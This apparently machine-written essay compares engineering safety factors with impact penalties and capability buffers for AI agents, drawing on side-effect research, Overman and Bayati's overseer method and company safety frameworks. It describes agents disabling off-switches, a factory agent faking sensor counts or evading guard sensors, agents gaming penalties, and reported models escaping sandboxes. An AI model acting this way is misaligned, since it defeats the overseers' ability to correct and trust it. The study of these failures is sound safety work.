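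Unlike cipher margins, building codes change based on the record of structures already standing. A beam that was strong enough in 1990 is still strong enough if nobody has altered it or its loads. An unchanged cipher can become weaker overnight, everywhere it is used, because somebody publishes a better attack. Cryptographers also have no failure rate to calibrate against, only a record of attempts to break the cipher. A margin therefore means little without knowing how hard people have tried, and Aumasson regards a cipher with no published attacks as the worst case.

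Searching for attacks now takes less effort. Anthropic also reports an early result on LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of its rounds needed $2^{86}$ operations, while the model's attack recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken, and its margin is still 11 rounds. But an opponent who can search this easily, like an AI searching for plans that get around a penalty, can turn a theoretical attack into a practical one while the official margin stays the same.

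## How would a safety factor on an AI's impact work?

Cryptographers can count a cipher's rounds, but an AI's impact has no natural unit, so designers must decide how to measure it before they can decide how much to allow. An impact penalty reduces an AI's reward by λ times the deviation from a baseline, so designers must choose the baseline, the measure of deviation and the penalty weight λ.

### The baseline

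A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause, such as a person eating a sandwich. An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing. But it keeps penalizing the agent for the intended results of its task, so a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards to avoid further penalties.

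Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Under this stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for each effect once, when it causes it. Some effects are delayed, though, and a vase that the robot sets on the belt is still whole one step later. The agent therefore compares two simulated futures, one that follows its action and one that follows doing nothing, and assumes it takes no further action in either. Lindner and colleagues object that, under this assumption, an agent considering a jump can't take its own landing into account.

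### Two measures of impact

Some earlier methods asked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. They propose relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

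$$d(s_t, b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(\mathrm{reach}(b, s) - \mathrm{reach}(s_t, s),\; 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all possible states, $|S|$ is their number, and $\mathrm{reach}(x, s)$ measures how easily the agent could get from $x$ to $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the number of steps doesn't matter, it is 1 for any state the agent can reach with certainty and 0 for any state it can't reach. Because of the maximum with 0, gains in reach add nothing to the penalty.

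If we ignore everything else in it, a room with two vases has four possible states: both vases whole, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four states by choosing which vases to break. After it breaks the left vase, it can reach only two, a loss of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, a loss of 0.75. The penalty now grows with the damage, but more and more slowly. In a room with a hundred vases, the first breakage still adds 0.5 to the penalty and each further one adds half as much as the one before, so the penalty for breaking fifty is barely higher than for breaking ten.

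Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced, looks at goals instead of states. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals besides its real one. The penalty is λ times the average change in how well the agent could pursue them, compared with doing nothing:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

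$N$ is the number of auxiliary goals and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose a robot is considering pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate will be stuck. If the robot does nothing, it could later earn 10, 8 and 6 points on three auxiliary goals. After the push, it could earn 10, 2 and 5. These scores differ by 0, 6 and 1, which average 2.33. Multiplying that average by λ = 0.5 gives a penalty of about 1.2 points for the push.

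The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designers had in mind, and Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. They reasoned that one change often affects many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor. An agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals will probably also keep its ability to pursue the intended one. In their tests, five random goals were enough.

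Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals, because a measure that counted only losses would not penalize actions such as disabling an off-switch. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue nearly any goal better than it could after a shutdown.

Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five tiny simulated worlds. The agent without a penalty pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. The relative reachability agent avoided the first two harms, but it still disabled its off-switch, and it put a rescued vase back on the belt. The AUP agent behaved well in all five worlds. Its random goals may not be the reason, because Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The AUP and relative reachability agents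 had perfect models of their worlds. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test.

### SafeLife

Relative reachability needs an estimate for every pair of states, which is feasible with dozens of states but not with billions. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test for methods that reduce side effects. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread through a whole pattern.

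Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked areas in three of the tasks and for removing red cells in the fourth. Green cells didn't affect the reward, so the agent had no reason to spare them. The researchers measured side effects by how much the green cells at the end differed from how they would have been without the agent.

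The researchers used one auxiliary goal, which was not designed by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and they used what it saw to train a neural network that compressed each view into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. Over the next million steps, another network learned how well the agent could pursue this goal. The agent then trained with the penalty for 3.9 million steps on most tasks, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

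| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Build grey cells, many green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, but a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value sometimes worked better. The simpler penalty protected green cells better than AUP on the red-cell task and on the building task with many green cells, although its agents earned less reward. Where yellow cells kept appearing, its agents usually wandered and earned nothing, probably because they were penalized for changes they hadn't caused.

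Extra strength makes an aircraft heavier, whereas the penalty on side effects came with higher reward on two of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. The higher reward is unlikely to hold in general, because an agent that already behaved optimally for its reward could not get more by also avoiding side effects.

The researchers mostly tested agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to rise as the researchers added more levels. The agent had no penalty for its first 1.1 million steps because it had not yet learned what to penalise. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that a method with such a warm-up offers no protection if the warm-up happens in the real world. If it happens in a simulation, what the agent learns may not carry over to the real world.

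### Choosing λ

When the SafeLife researchers raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. A single λ also has to suit very different decisions. In Krakovna and colleagues' examples, it must be high enough to keep the agent from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but low enough to let it break eggs to make an omelette.

Turner and colleagues interpret λ loosely as the designers' belief about how badly they may have misspecified the reward. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, because an agent with too high a λ wastes time, while one with too low a λ may do damage. Engineers test a wing in the opposite direction, increasing the load until it breaks.

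In the small simulated worlds, the researchers had a rough starting point for choosing λ, which most real tasks don't offer. They divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. Reaching the main goal ended the episode and removed all of that ability, so the penalty was exactly λ. The reward for reaching the goal was 1, so with λ above 1 the agent never went there.

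Suppose an agent can take a careful route worth 10 points with an impact of 1, or a damaging shortcut worth 18 points with an impact of 3. It can also do nothing, which scores 0.

| λ | Careful route (10 − λ) | Damaging shortcut (18 − 3λ) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | Shortcut |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Careful route |
| 9 | 1 | −9 | Careful route |
| 11 | −1 | −15 | Nothing |

The careful route beats the shortcut when λ is above 4 and beats doing nothing when λ is below 10, so any value between 4 and 10 works.

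Now suppose the deviation measure wrongly puts the shortcut's impact at 1.5. The shortcut then scores 18 − 1.5λ, which stays positive until λ reaches 12. The careful route scores higher only when λ is above 16, but then both score below zero and the agent does nothing. So no value of λ makes the agent take the careful route. A designer who starts at 20 and lowers λ slowly will see the agent do nothing until λ drops below 12, when it takes the damaging shortcut.

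This happens because an option beats doing nothing once λ falls below its reward per unit of measured impact. If λ is lowered slowly from a high value, the first option to beat doing nothing is therefore the one with the highest ratio. The careful route earns 10 points per unit. The shortcut earns 6 per unit at its true impact of 3, but 12 per unit when that impact is wrongly measured as 1.5.

The two routes tie when the measured impact of the shortcut is 1.8. The penalty can therefore still work when the measure understates the shortcut's impact by a factor of up to 3 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.67, which is the closest thing it has to a safety factor. The actual factor depends on λ. At λ = 9 the agent switches to the shortcut when its measured impact falls below 1.89, which gives a factor of 1.59. At λ = 5 it switches below 2.6, which gives a factor of only 1.15. The rewards and impacts of the two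 routes keep the factor from exceeding 1.67 at any λ, whereas the maker of a hook can get a larger factor by adding steel. An agent that searches through more plans is also more likely to find one whose impact the measure misreads.

Lowering λ can go wrong even when the measure is accurate. Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who uses fixed steps may jump over the useful range. A designer who starts at 35 and lowers λ by 8 at a time goes from 11, where the agent does nothing, to 3, where it takes the shortcut. Smaller steps would solve the problem here, but Armstrong and Levinstein, who proposed an early impact measure, warned in 2017 that the useful range can be very small. If the shortcut's true impact were 1.9, for example, λ would have to lie between 8.9 and 10.

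### Penalties on language-model agents

Many current agents are language models that use tools such as email and code editors, and they often cause side effects. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models took an unauthorised action, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of all runs and 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. Some models caused this kind of damage 4.7 times as often as others that completed a similar share of tasks. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed over 95% of their tasks on average but succeeded without causing harm in only 37%. The researchers chose the tasks to study this kind of harm, so 37% probably understates how often agents succeed safely in ordinary work.

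*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is probably the closest test of AUP on such agents. AUP depends on how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, which is hard to calculate for a language model. Overman and Bayati replace those calculations with scores from weaker models, which they call overseers. Each overseer scores the actions the agent is considering, including a cautious fallback. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and the fallback's. The agent takes the action whose value minus λ times its penalty is highest.

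They don't choose λ in advance but adjust it after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm from the latest step, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the designers will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a fully harmful step raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless steps cancel one fully harmful step, so λ settles where about one step in ten does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm converges to at most α regardless of the situations the agent encounters. The proof assumes that the fallback is harmless and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. The smaller this difference is for a harmful action, the larger λ has to become.

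They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels that mark unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. These are the averages for ten runs of one game:

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
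| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The results stayed close to the targets, and the loosest target did not reduce the reward. But the experimenters found the fallback by estimating the violations for each available action, and designers will often lack that information.

Overman and Bayati also had weaker models review code from a stronger agent that they had told to write unsafe code about half the time. Without a penalty, 55% of the chosen solutions were unsafe. When the target was 5%, the unsafe share was 5.0%, but the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%. Always choosing the most minimal attempt would have solved 12.0%, so the penalty removed most of the benefit of the stronger agent's extra work.

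Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. The method also needs time to converge. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and a λ of 1 would make the agent completely safe. Under their proof, the average harm after $t$ steps could still exceed the target by up to 11 ÷ (t + 1). This limit falls below 1 in 14,000, the Eurocode's failure probability for an ordinary building over 50 years, only after about 154,000 steps.

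A narrower approach is to penalise particular bad steps during training. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents that earn reward for the outcome and lose it for breaking rules along the way, for example by repeating a request that somebody has just refused. In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, these agents kept a high success rate and almost never broke the rules. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, although the small model tested rarely solved the tasks with or without it. Because designers write each rule down, such penalties avoid the problem of measuring impact, but they don't cover the unlisted harms that a general impact penalty is meant to prevent.

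### A capped reward and a penalty to match

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) uses the engineering precedent directly, with the example of an engineer who checks a bridge on a computer using a safety factor of 3. The factor covers variation in the steel, which manufacturers measure well, and future weather and traffic, which are less certain. It also covers feedback, such as wind that sets the deck oscillating, which is hard to estimate by any method. Holtman expects feedback between a learning AI and people to be even harder to estimate.

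Holtman imagines an advanced agent that runs a car factory and earns reward for each car that a sensor counts. The agent might find it easier to break into its own computer and feed in a false count than to build cars. He therefore puts the computer in a separate building, surrounds it with sensors that detect any new object within 5 metres, and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when they detect one. He compares choosing the distance of 5 metres to choosing the bridge's safety factor of 3. His penalty applies to one specified event, so it avoids the difficulty of measuring impact in general.

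No fixed penalty could deter an agent that expects cheating to bring unlimited reward, so Holtman first caps the reward. He sets the cap at twice the production the designers expect over the next few months. He then makes the penalty large enough to cancel the most the agent could earn under the cap.

Suppose the factory should build 100 cars a day at one point each, and each day's reward counts for 1% less than the previous day's. Honest production is then worth 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 points in total. With a cap of 200 points a day, a false count could earn at most 20,000, so the penalty is set at 20,000. The agent could gain only 10,000 points by cheating, half the penalty, so it should expect to lose points by cheating if it thinks the chance of setting off the sensors is above 50%.

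The protection therefore depends on what the agent predicts. In one of Holtman's thought experiments, the agent paints a robot with pink polka dots, a pattern it has never seen on a robot in that building. It wrongly estimates that the robot has a 0.027% chance of triggering the penalty at each time step. In the example above, the expected penalty would be only 5.4 points per step, so the agent would send the robot in. Holtman thinks such a large error is unlikely in a commercially useful system, since it is fairly easy to predict that a sensor will detect a robot.

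An enormous penalty would cover even that error, but it would make a tiny chance of triggering the penalty outweigh the agent's work. Suppose the penalty is a billion points, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each day that a storm or an intruder sets off the sensors. The expected loss is 10,000 points a day, against 100 points from building cars. Holtman warns that a capable agent would then divert all its resources to guarding its computer, which would be economically useless and might endanger people who never meant to attack it. With a penalty of 20,000, the expected loss is only 0.2 points a day. An oversized penalty can therefore change what the agent does, whereas too much steel only makes a hook heavy and expensive.

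Holtman also suggests a decoy in case the agent finds a way past the sensors. The designers put a button inside a second guarded zone, and the agent earns a high reward if it presses the button without setting off the sensors there. Pressing it also shuts the agent down. An agent that has learned to evade the sensors would do best to press the button first, so the flaw would show up where it does little harm. Similarly, American engineers design steel members to give way before the connections between them.

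He doesn't offer a formula for the size of the zone or the exact penalty. He expects people to watch how the agent responds and adjust the numbers through a terminal that lets them replace its reward function. He bases the initial choice on what he calls a safety culture, an industry's written and unwritten rules for making safety decisions that science alone can't settle. Designers use these rules to decide which simulations and tests to run and where an expert's gut feeling is acceptable. The rules also reflect a society's values. For example, car engineers accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft engineers do.

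Nobody could justify the aircraft safety factor of 1.5 statistically in 1930, but engineers adopted it, tested airframes against it and kept it. Holtman doubts that AI will get a single safety culture of its own and thinks existing industries are more likely to add rules for AI to the ones they already have. A carmaker and a hospital could then reasonably settle on different penalties for similar agents.

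## Which conditions for a working margin does AI meet?

Holtman's 5-metre zone works only if the designers know which event they fear and can surround it with sensors. A penalty on impact in general has to work without that knowledge. A hook's safety factor does too, but it relies on some properties of steel and hanging weights that an AI's behaviour may not share.

### One quantity for many harms

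One safety factor covers an engine, a storm and an arithmetic error because all three can endanger a structure through load. Impact measures are attempts to find a similar quantity for an AI. Relative reachability counts lost states and AUP counts changes in ability, and researchers can measure both, at least in small environments. But two harms can score the same even if one matters much more to people.

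Suppose a hospital robot works in a room with a vase and the only copy of the patients' records, each either intact or destroyed. As with the two vases, destroying either one cuts the number of states the robot can reach from four to two, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for each.

Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people value some states much more than others, and they suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps one that the agent learns from human feedback. In the hospital, the penalty for destroying the records can never be more than twice the penalty for breaking the vase, however heavily the states with intact records are weighted. This is because breaking the vase always removes half of the total weight. If states with intact records count ten times as much as the others, for example, the penalty is 20 ÷ 22, or about 0.91, for destroying the records and 11 ÷ 22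 = 0.5 for breaking the vase. To do better, the designers would have to describe what matters in more detail, a task they had hoped a general penalty would spare them.

Some harms barely change an impact measure. Krakovna and colleagues also considered empowerment, which is roughly how many different futures an agent can reliably bring about. If an agent destroyed one object and replaced it with another that offered as many possibilities, its empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty on lost empowerment would then be zero. AUP may have a similar gap, because a language-model agent that emails a patient's history to the wrong person can still pursue nearly all its other goals as well as before.

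Load breaks a hook, whereas a loss of options only tends to accompany harm. This weaker connection may be good enough for broken vases and spilled paint, which Turner and colleagues had in mind, but it gives designers less reason to expect protection from harms they haven't thought of.

### Where failure begins

A manufacturer can break a hundred hooks and learn that they fail at around 500 kg. An AI's impact has no comparable threshold, because how much is harmful depends on what the agent changes. Krakovna and colleagues reject a fixed limit on impact. They point out that if an agent always had to be able to restore the starting state, it could never break eggs to make an omelette, however much anyone wanted one. They penalize impact instead, so that a large enough reward can justify it.

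This lets a large enough reward outweigh the margin, whereas a hook doesn't hold more because its cargo is valuable. Holtman's cap on the reward restores something like a limit, but only if the designers know how much reward a harmful plan could get under the cap.

A poor measure can also give safe and harmful actions the same score. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where the agent could still move it again. Neither choice lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because even if it pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the wrong side of the box. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state is therefore at its maximum in both cases.

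The penalties were equal, so the agent took the shorter route and trapped the box. The researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300, and none of them helped. Relative reachability and AUP both passed this test, because a box in a corner rules out many more states and goals than a box away from the walls.

### When extra margin does harm

Extra strength makes a hook heavier and more expensive but no less safe. Earthquake engineers can't assume the same of a building. Making a building strong enough to survive a rare, violent earthquake undamaged is usually too expensive, so they choose parts that will bend permanently and absorb energy, typically the ends of beams, and make the columns and joints stronger than those parts. The New Zealand engineers Robert Park and Thomas Paulay did much to develop this method, called capacity design, in the 1970s. Like a fuse, the beam ends protect the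 rest of the structure only if they give way first, so making them too strong can make the building less safe.

Suppose a concrete beam is 6 metres long and its ends start to bend permanently at 300 kilonewton-metres (kNm). When an earthquake bends both ends this far, the shear force, which acts to slice through the beam, is 2 × 300 ÷ 6 = 100 kN, ignoring the weight on the beam. The engineer gives the beam a shear strength of 130 kN. If the steel mill then delivers bars 40% stronger than ordered, the ends don't start to bend permanently until 420 kNm, when the shear force would be 140 kN. The beam therefore breaks suddenly in shear instead of bending slowly. For this reason, American rules for concrete buildings in earthquake zones limit how far the steel may exceed its specified strength.

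The extra strength does harm here because it changes which part gives way. The beam is safe again if the engineer also raises the shear strength, so the harm comes from raising one strength without the other. An impact penalty can do harm more directly, by giving the agent a reason to do something it otherwise wouldn't have done.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this with two conveyor belts, each in a simulated world of a few squares. The first belt carries a dish of sushi one square at a time towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there by passing through the sushi's square, which knocks the dish off the belt, or by an equally short route that avoids it. The second belt carries a vase towards the end, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off.

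The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 rounds and scored its behaviour from 0, for the harmful behaviour, to 1, for the best possible. These are the results for a version of relative reachability that also charges for changes the agent could reverse with some effort:

| Baseline for the penalty | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| The world at the start | 0 | Good |
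| The world if the agent had never acted | Near 1 | 0 |
| The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Near 1 | Good |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt. If the person had eaten it, the agent could no longer have reached any state that contained the dish, so it would have received a penalty. Knocking the dish off added no steps, so even a tiny penalty made interference the better choice.

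With the second baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected its 50 points, and put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase breaks in the world where the agent never acted, so it counted as a deviation for as long as it stayed intact. Suppose, to simplify, that the agent loses λ points for each step the vase spends off the belt and has no other penalties. In a round of 20 steps, an agent that removes the vase at step 2 and leaves it off scores 50 − 19λ. An agent that puts it back two steps later scores 50 − 2λ. Putting it back scores higher for any positive λ, so only a weight of zero could save the vase. A larger λ widens the gap, and if λ is above 25, even the second plan scores below zero, so the agent never touches the vase and it breaks anyway.

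Both penalized agents behaved worse than the agent with no penalty, whereas extra steel rarely makes a structure worse. One crude measure avoided the sushi mistake, but only because its penalty was always at the maximum and so didn't affect the agent's choice. The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with skipping it, avoided both mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim that it avoids every bad incentive, and nobody had a list of these incentives before researchers built test worlds to look for them.

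### Doing nothing

Stepwise baselines assume that inaction is a sensible reference point. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline but admit that it is hard to define such a baseline without referring to the task.

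The same problem can cause worse harm than spilled coffee. AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Steering around a bend preserves a great deal of ability that a crash would destroy, so AUP counts it as a large impact and counts letting go of the wheel as none. If the designers raise λ to be cautious, the reward for driving has to outweigh a larger penalty for staying on the road.

Stopping is not always safe, as engineers know from reactors, which need cooling even after they have shut down. Inaction is probably a good baseline for an agent that tidies a room, but the designers of one that runs a power grid or monitors a patient would need to specify a safe way of stopping. That takes detailed knowledge of the task, which a general penalty does not require.

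### Calibrating the number

Writers of building codes set their targets from buildings that had stood for decades, and the Air Corps took its safety factor of 1.5 from aircraft already flying. Krakovna and colleagues instead chose their penalty weights in simulated worlds. Each world had a hidden performance function that measured what the designers wanted, and the researchers kept the weight that did best on it. This is a fair way to compare penalties in an experiment, but in practice designers who had such a function could use it as the reward and wouldn't need a penalty.

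Tests do produce a record of small, frequent harms, such as an office agent contacting the wrong person, and a method like Overman and Bayati's can adjust λ to keep them at a chosen rate. AI is also easier to test than steel in one respect, because every copy of a model is the same and each run costs little. About 42,000 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 14,000, the Eurocode's figure for an ordinary building. This follows from the same reasoning as the reactor analysts' 59 runs, but engineers could not load 42,000 buildings to run such a test. The result would hold only for situations like those tested, though, and an agent with an email account and a web browser meets far more variety than a bridge does.

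There is little data for calibrating a margin against rare, severe harms from AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged that methods were too immature for good quantitative analysis of the risks of general-purpose AI. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes tools used in older industries, including mathematical models that quantify the risk of each design choice, with numerical limits set by regulators. AI developers still seem to be some way from using these tools. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, says that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

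Testing an AI agent to its limits is also less contained than testing a wing until it breaks, which happens in a hangar. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and models from several leading developers escaped their safeguards and isolated test environments. Such a test can therefore cause the kind of harm it was meant to detect.

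### What the margin costs

Extra metal adds weight at a fairly steady rate, but the performance lost to an impact penalty is harder to predict. In Overman and Bayati's tests, the loss ranged from none under a loose target to half of the solved problems under a strict one.

An AI developer that adopts a margin alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Makers of large airliners don't lose business this way because all of them have to meet the factor of 1.5. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September 2026 despite the competitive loss. In November the company proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, partly so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage.

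Google similarly says in its framework that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. It also says it may consider competitors when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that if other public models are about as capable and have few protections, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. This makes some sense for misuse, because a criminal can use whichever model is least protected. But no building code lets an engineer use less steel because another bridge is weak, and if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the margin for all of them.

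### Safety reserves in machine learning

Researchers began applying engineering margins to machine learning at least a decade ago. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) looked for counterparts to the four strategies Möller and Hansson listed. He matched inherently safe design with models that people can interpret, and safety reserves with training objectives that go beyond average accuracy.

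Varshney and Alemzadeh's *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) covers both ratios and differences. The uncertainty in question is that the data a model meets in use may differ from the data it learned from, in some way θ that nobody knows in advance. Let $E(h,\theta)$ be the average error of model $h$ under θ, and let $E^*(\theta)$ be the lowest error that any model could achieve if its designers knew θ. The designers then choose $h$ to keep one of these small:

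$$\max_\theta \frac{E(h,\theta)}{E^*(\theta)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\theta \big[E(h,\theta)-E^*(\theta)\big]$$

Suppose a diagnostic model makes errors on 5% of patients at one hospital and 9% at another, where the best possible models would make errors on 4% and 6%. The model's error rate is 1.25 times the best possible rate at the first hospital and 1.5 times at the second, so its worst ratio is 1.5. The differences are 1 and 3 percentage points, so its worst difference is 3 points.

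Unlike a hook's safety factor, this ratio is better when it is smaller, because it measures how far the model falls short of the best available one. If the best available model would still kill patients, a ratio of 1 doesn't make this model safe. The ratio is useful for preparing for unfamiliar data, but it isn't a reserve between normal use and failure.

The survey *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) concluded that conventional engineering safety standards don't apply directly to the design of learning algorithms. It noted that industrial standards instead suggest limiting where a critical learned component may operate, much as the flight envelope limits an aircraft. That advice is harder to follow with a general-purpose model because its customers decide what to use it for.

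### Margins before a capability threshold

Recent AI rules and company policies use engineers' vocabulary more literally. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) catalogues ways to manage the risks of general-purpose AI, including demonstrating a "margin of safety". Developers would show an acceptable distance between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities, and track that distance with scores on simpler or substitute tasks. Gipiškis and colleagues equate this margin with a safety factor and mention factors of 4 or more for fasteners on critical structures. Where a large margin is impractical, they suggest inspecting more often.

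Test scores don't support a safety factor of 4 very well. A hook rated for 100 kg that breaks at 400 kg has that factor because the kilogram scale starts at a true zero and each kilogram adds the same load. A model that solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks isn't a quarter as dangerous as one that solves 80%, because the ratio of their scores depends on which tasks happen to be in the set.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a safety margin. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. For each of the main severe risks, a company has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

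The Code requires this margin to account for the possibility that a model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of what it can do, and that its safeguards fail. This resembles the list of uncertainties behind a set of partial factors, but the Code gives no values and requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Companies may also express a risk as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", in which case the margin is the gap between two such words. They must explain their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. Regulators can compare these explanations, and perhaps eventually use the record to calibrate margins.

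Google's margin is more specific. Its framework defines critical capability levels, each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way, such as helping with a cyberattack. Google sets an alert threshold below each level and calls the gap a safety buffer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the original policy, explains that the buffer covers the time between rounds of testing. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, to catch less extreme dangers sooner.

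The buffer has to be large enough to cover progress between tests. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every four months and Google tests every three. A model could then improve by a factor of $2^{3/4}$, or about 1.7, before the next test, so the alert threshold should be no higher than about 59% of the critical level. If ability doubled every two months instead, the threshold would have to fall to about 35%. Unlike the margin of a hook hanging on a wall, this buffer shrinks as models improve. Google says it may test more often or move the thresholds if the buffer is no longer adequate.

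Google can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. A threshold that triggers too early needs adjusting, but NASA's officials also had reasons each time they relaxed the limit on the Shuttle's turbine blades, so an outsider would want to see the evidence for each change.

Other developers have relied on similar distances. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next capability threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible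 Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and provides for outside review.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company placed the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one of its highest thresholds, and required stronger safeguards for its release. Whereas a bridge collapses when loaded past its point of failure, a model that crosses a capability threshold becomes subject to stricter rules. The buffer gives the company time to prepare those rules, and protection after the crossing depends on how good they are.

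All these margins limit a measured capability, whereas an impact penalty limits what an agent changes. An office agent that deletes the wrong customer database has a large impact without any dangerous skill, so it would pass every threshold test. A model that could write a devastating computer virus has no impact while it is unused. On a building site, a capability threshold would limit how powerful a crane the contractor may bring, while an impact penalty would penalize the damage the crane did.

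OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would go further and limit how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, and raise that limit as safety measures improve. The company suggests perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, as the nearest thing to a single scale. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions of the next word are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and it accepts that no intelligence score guarantees that people can control a system. Developers would pass the initial threshold by showing that they can monitor what their systems do.

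## Can a margin hold against an AI that optimises against it?

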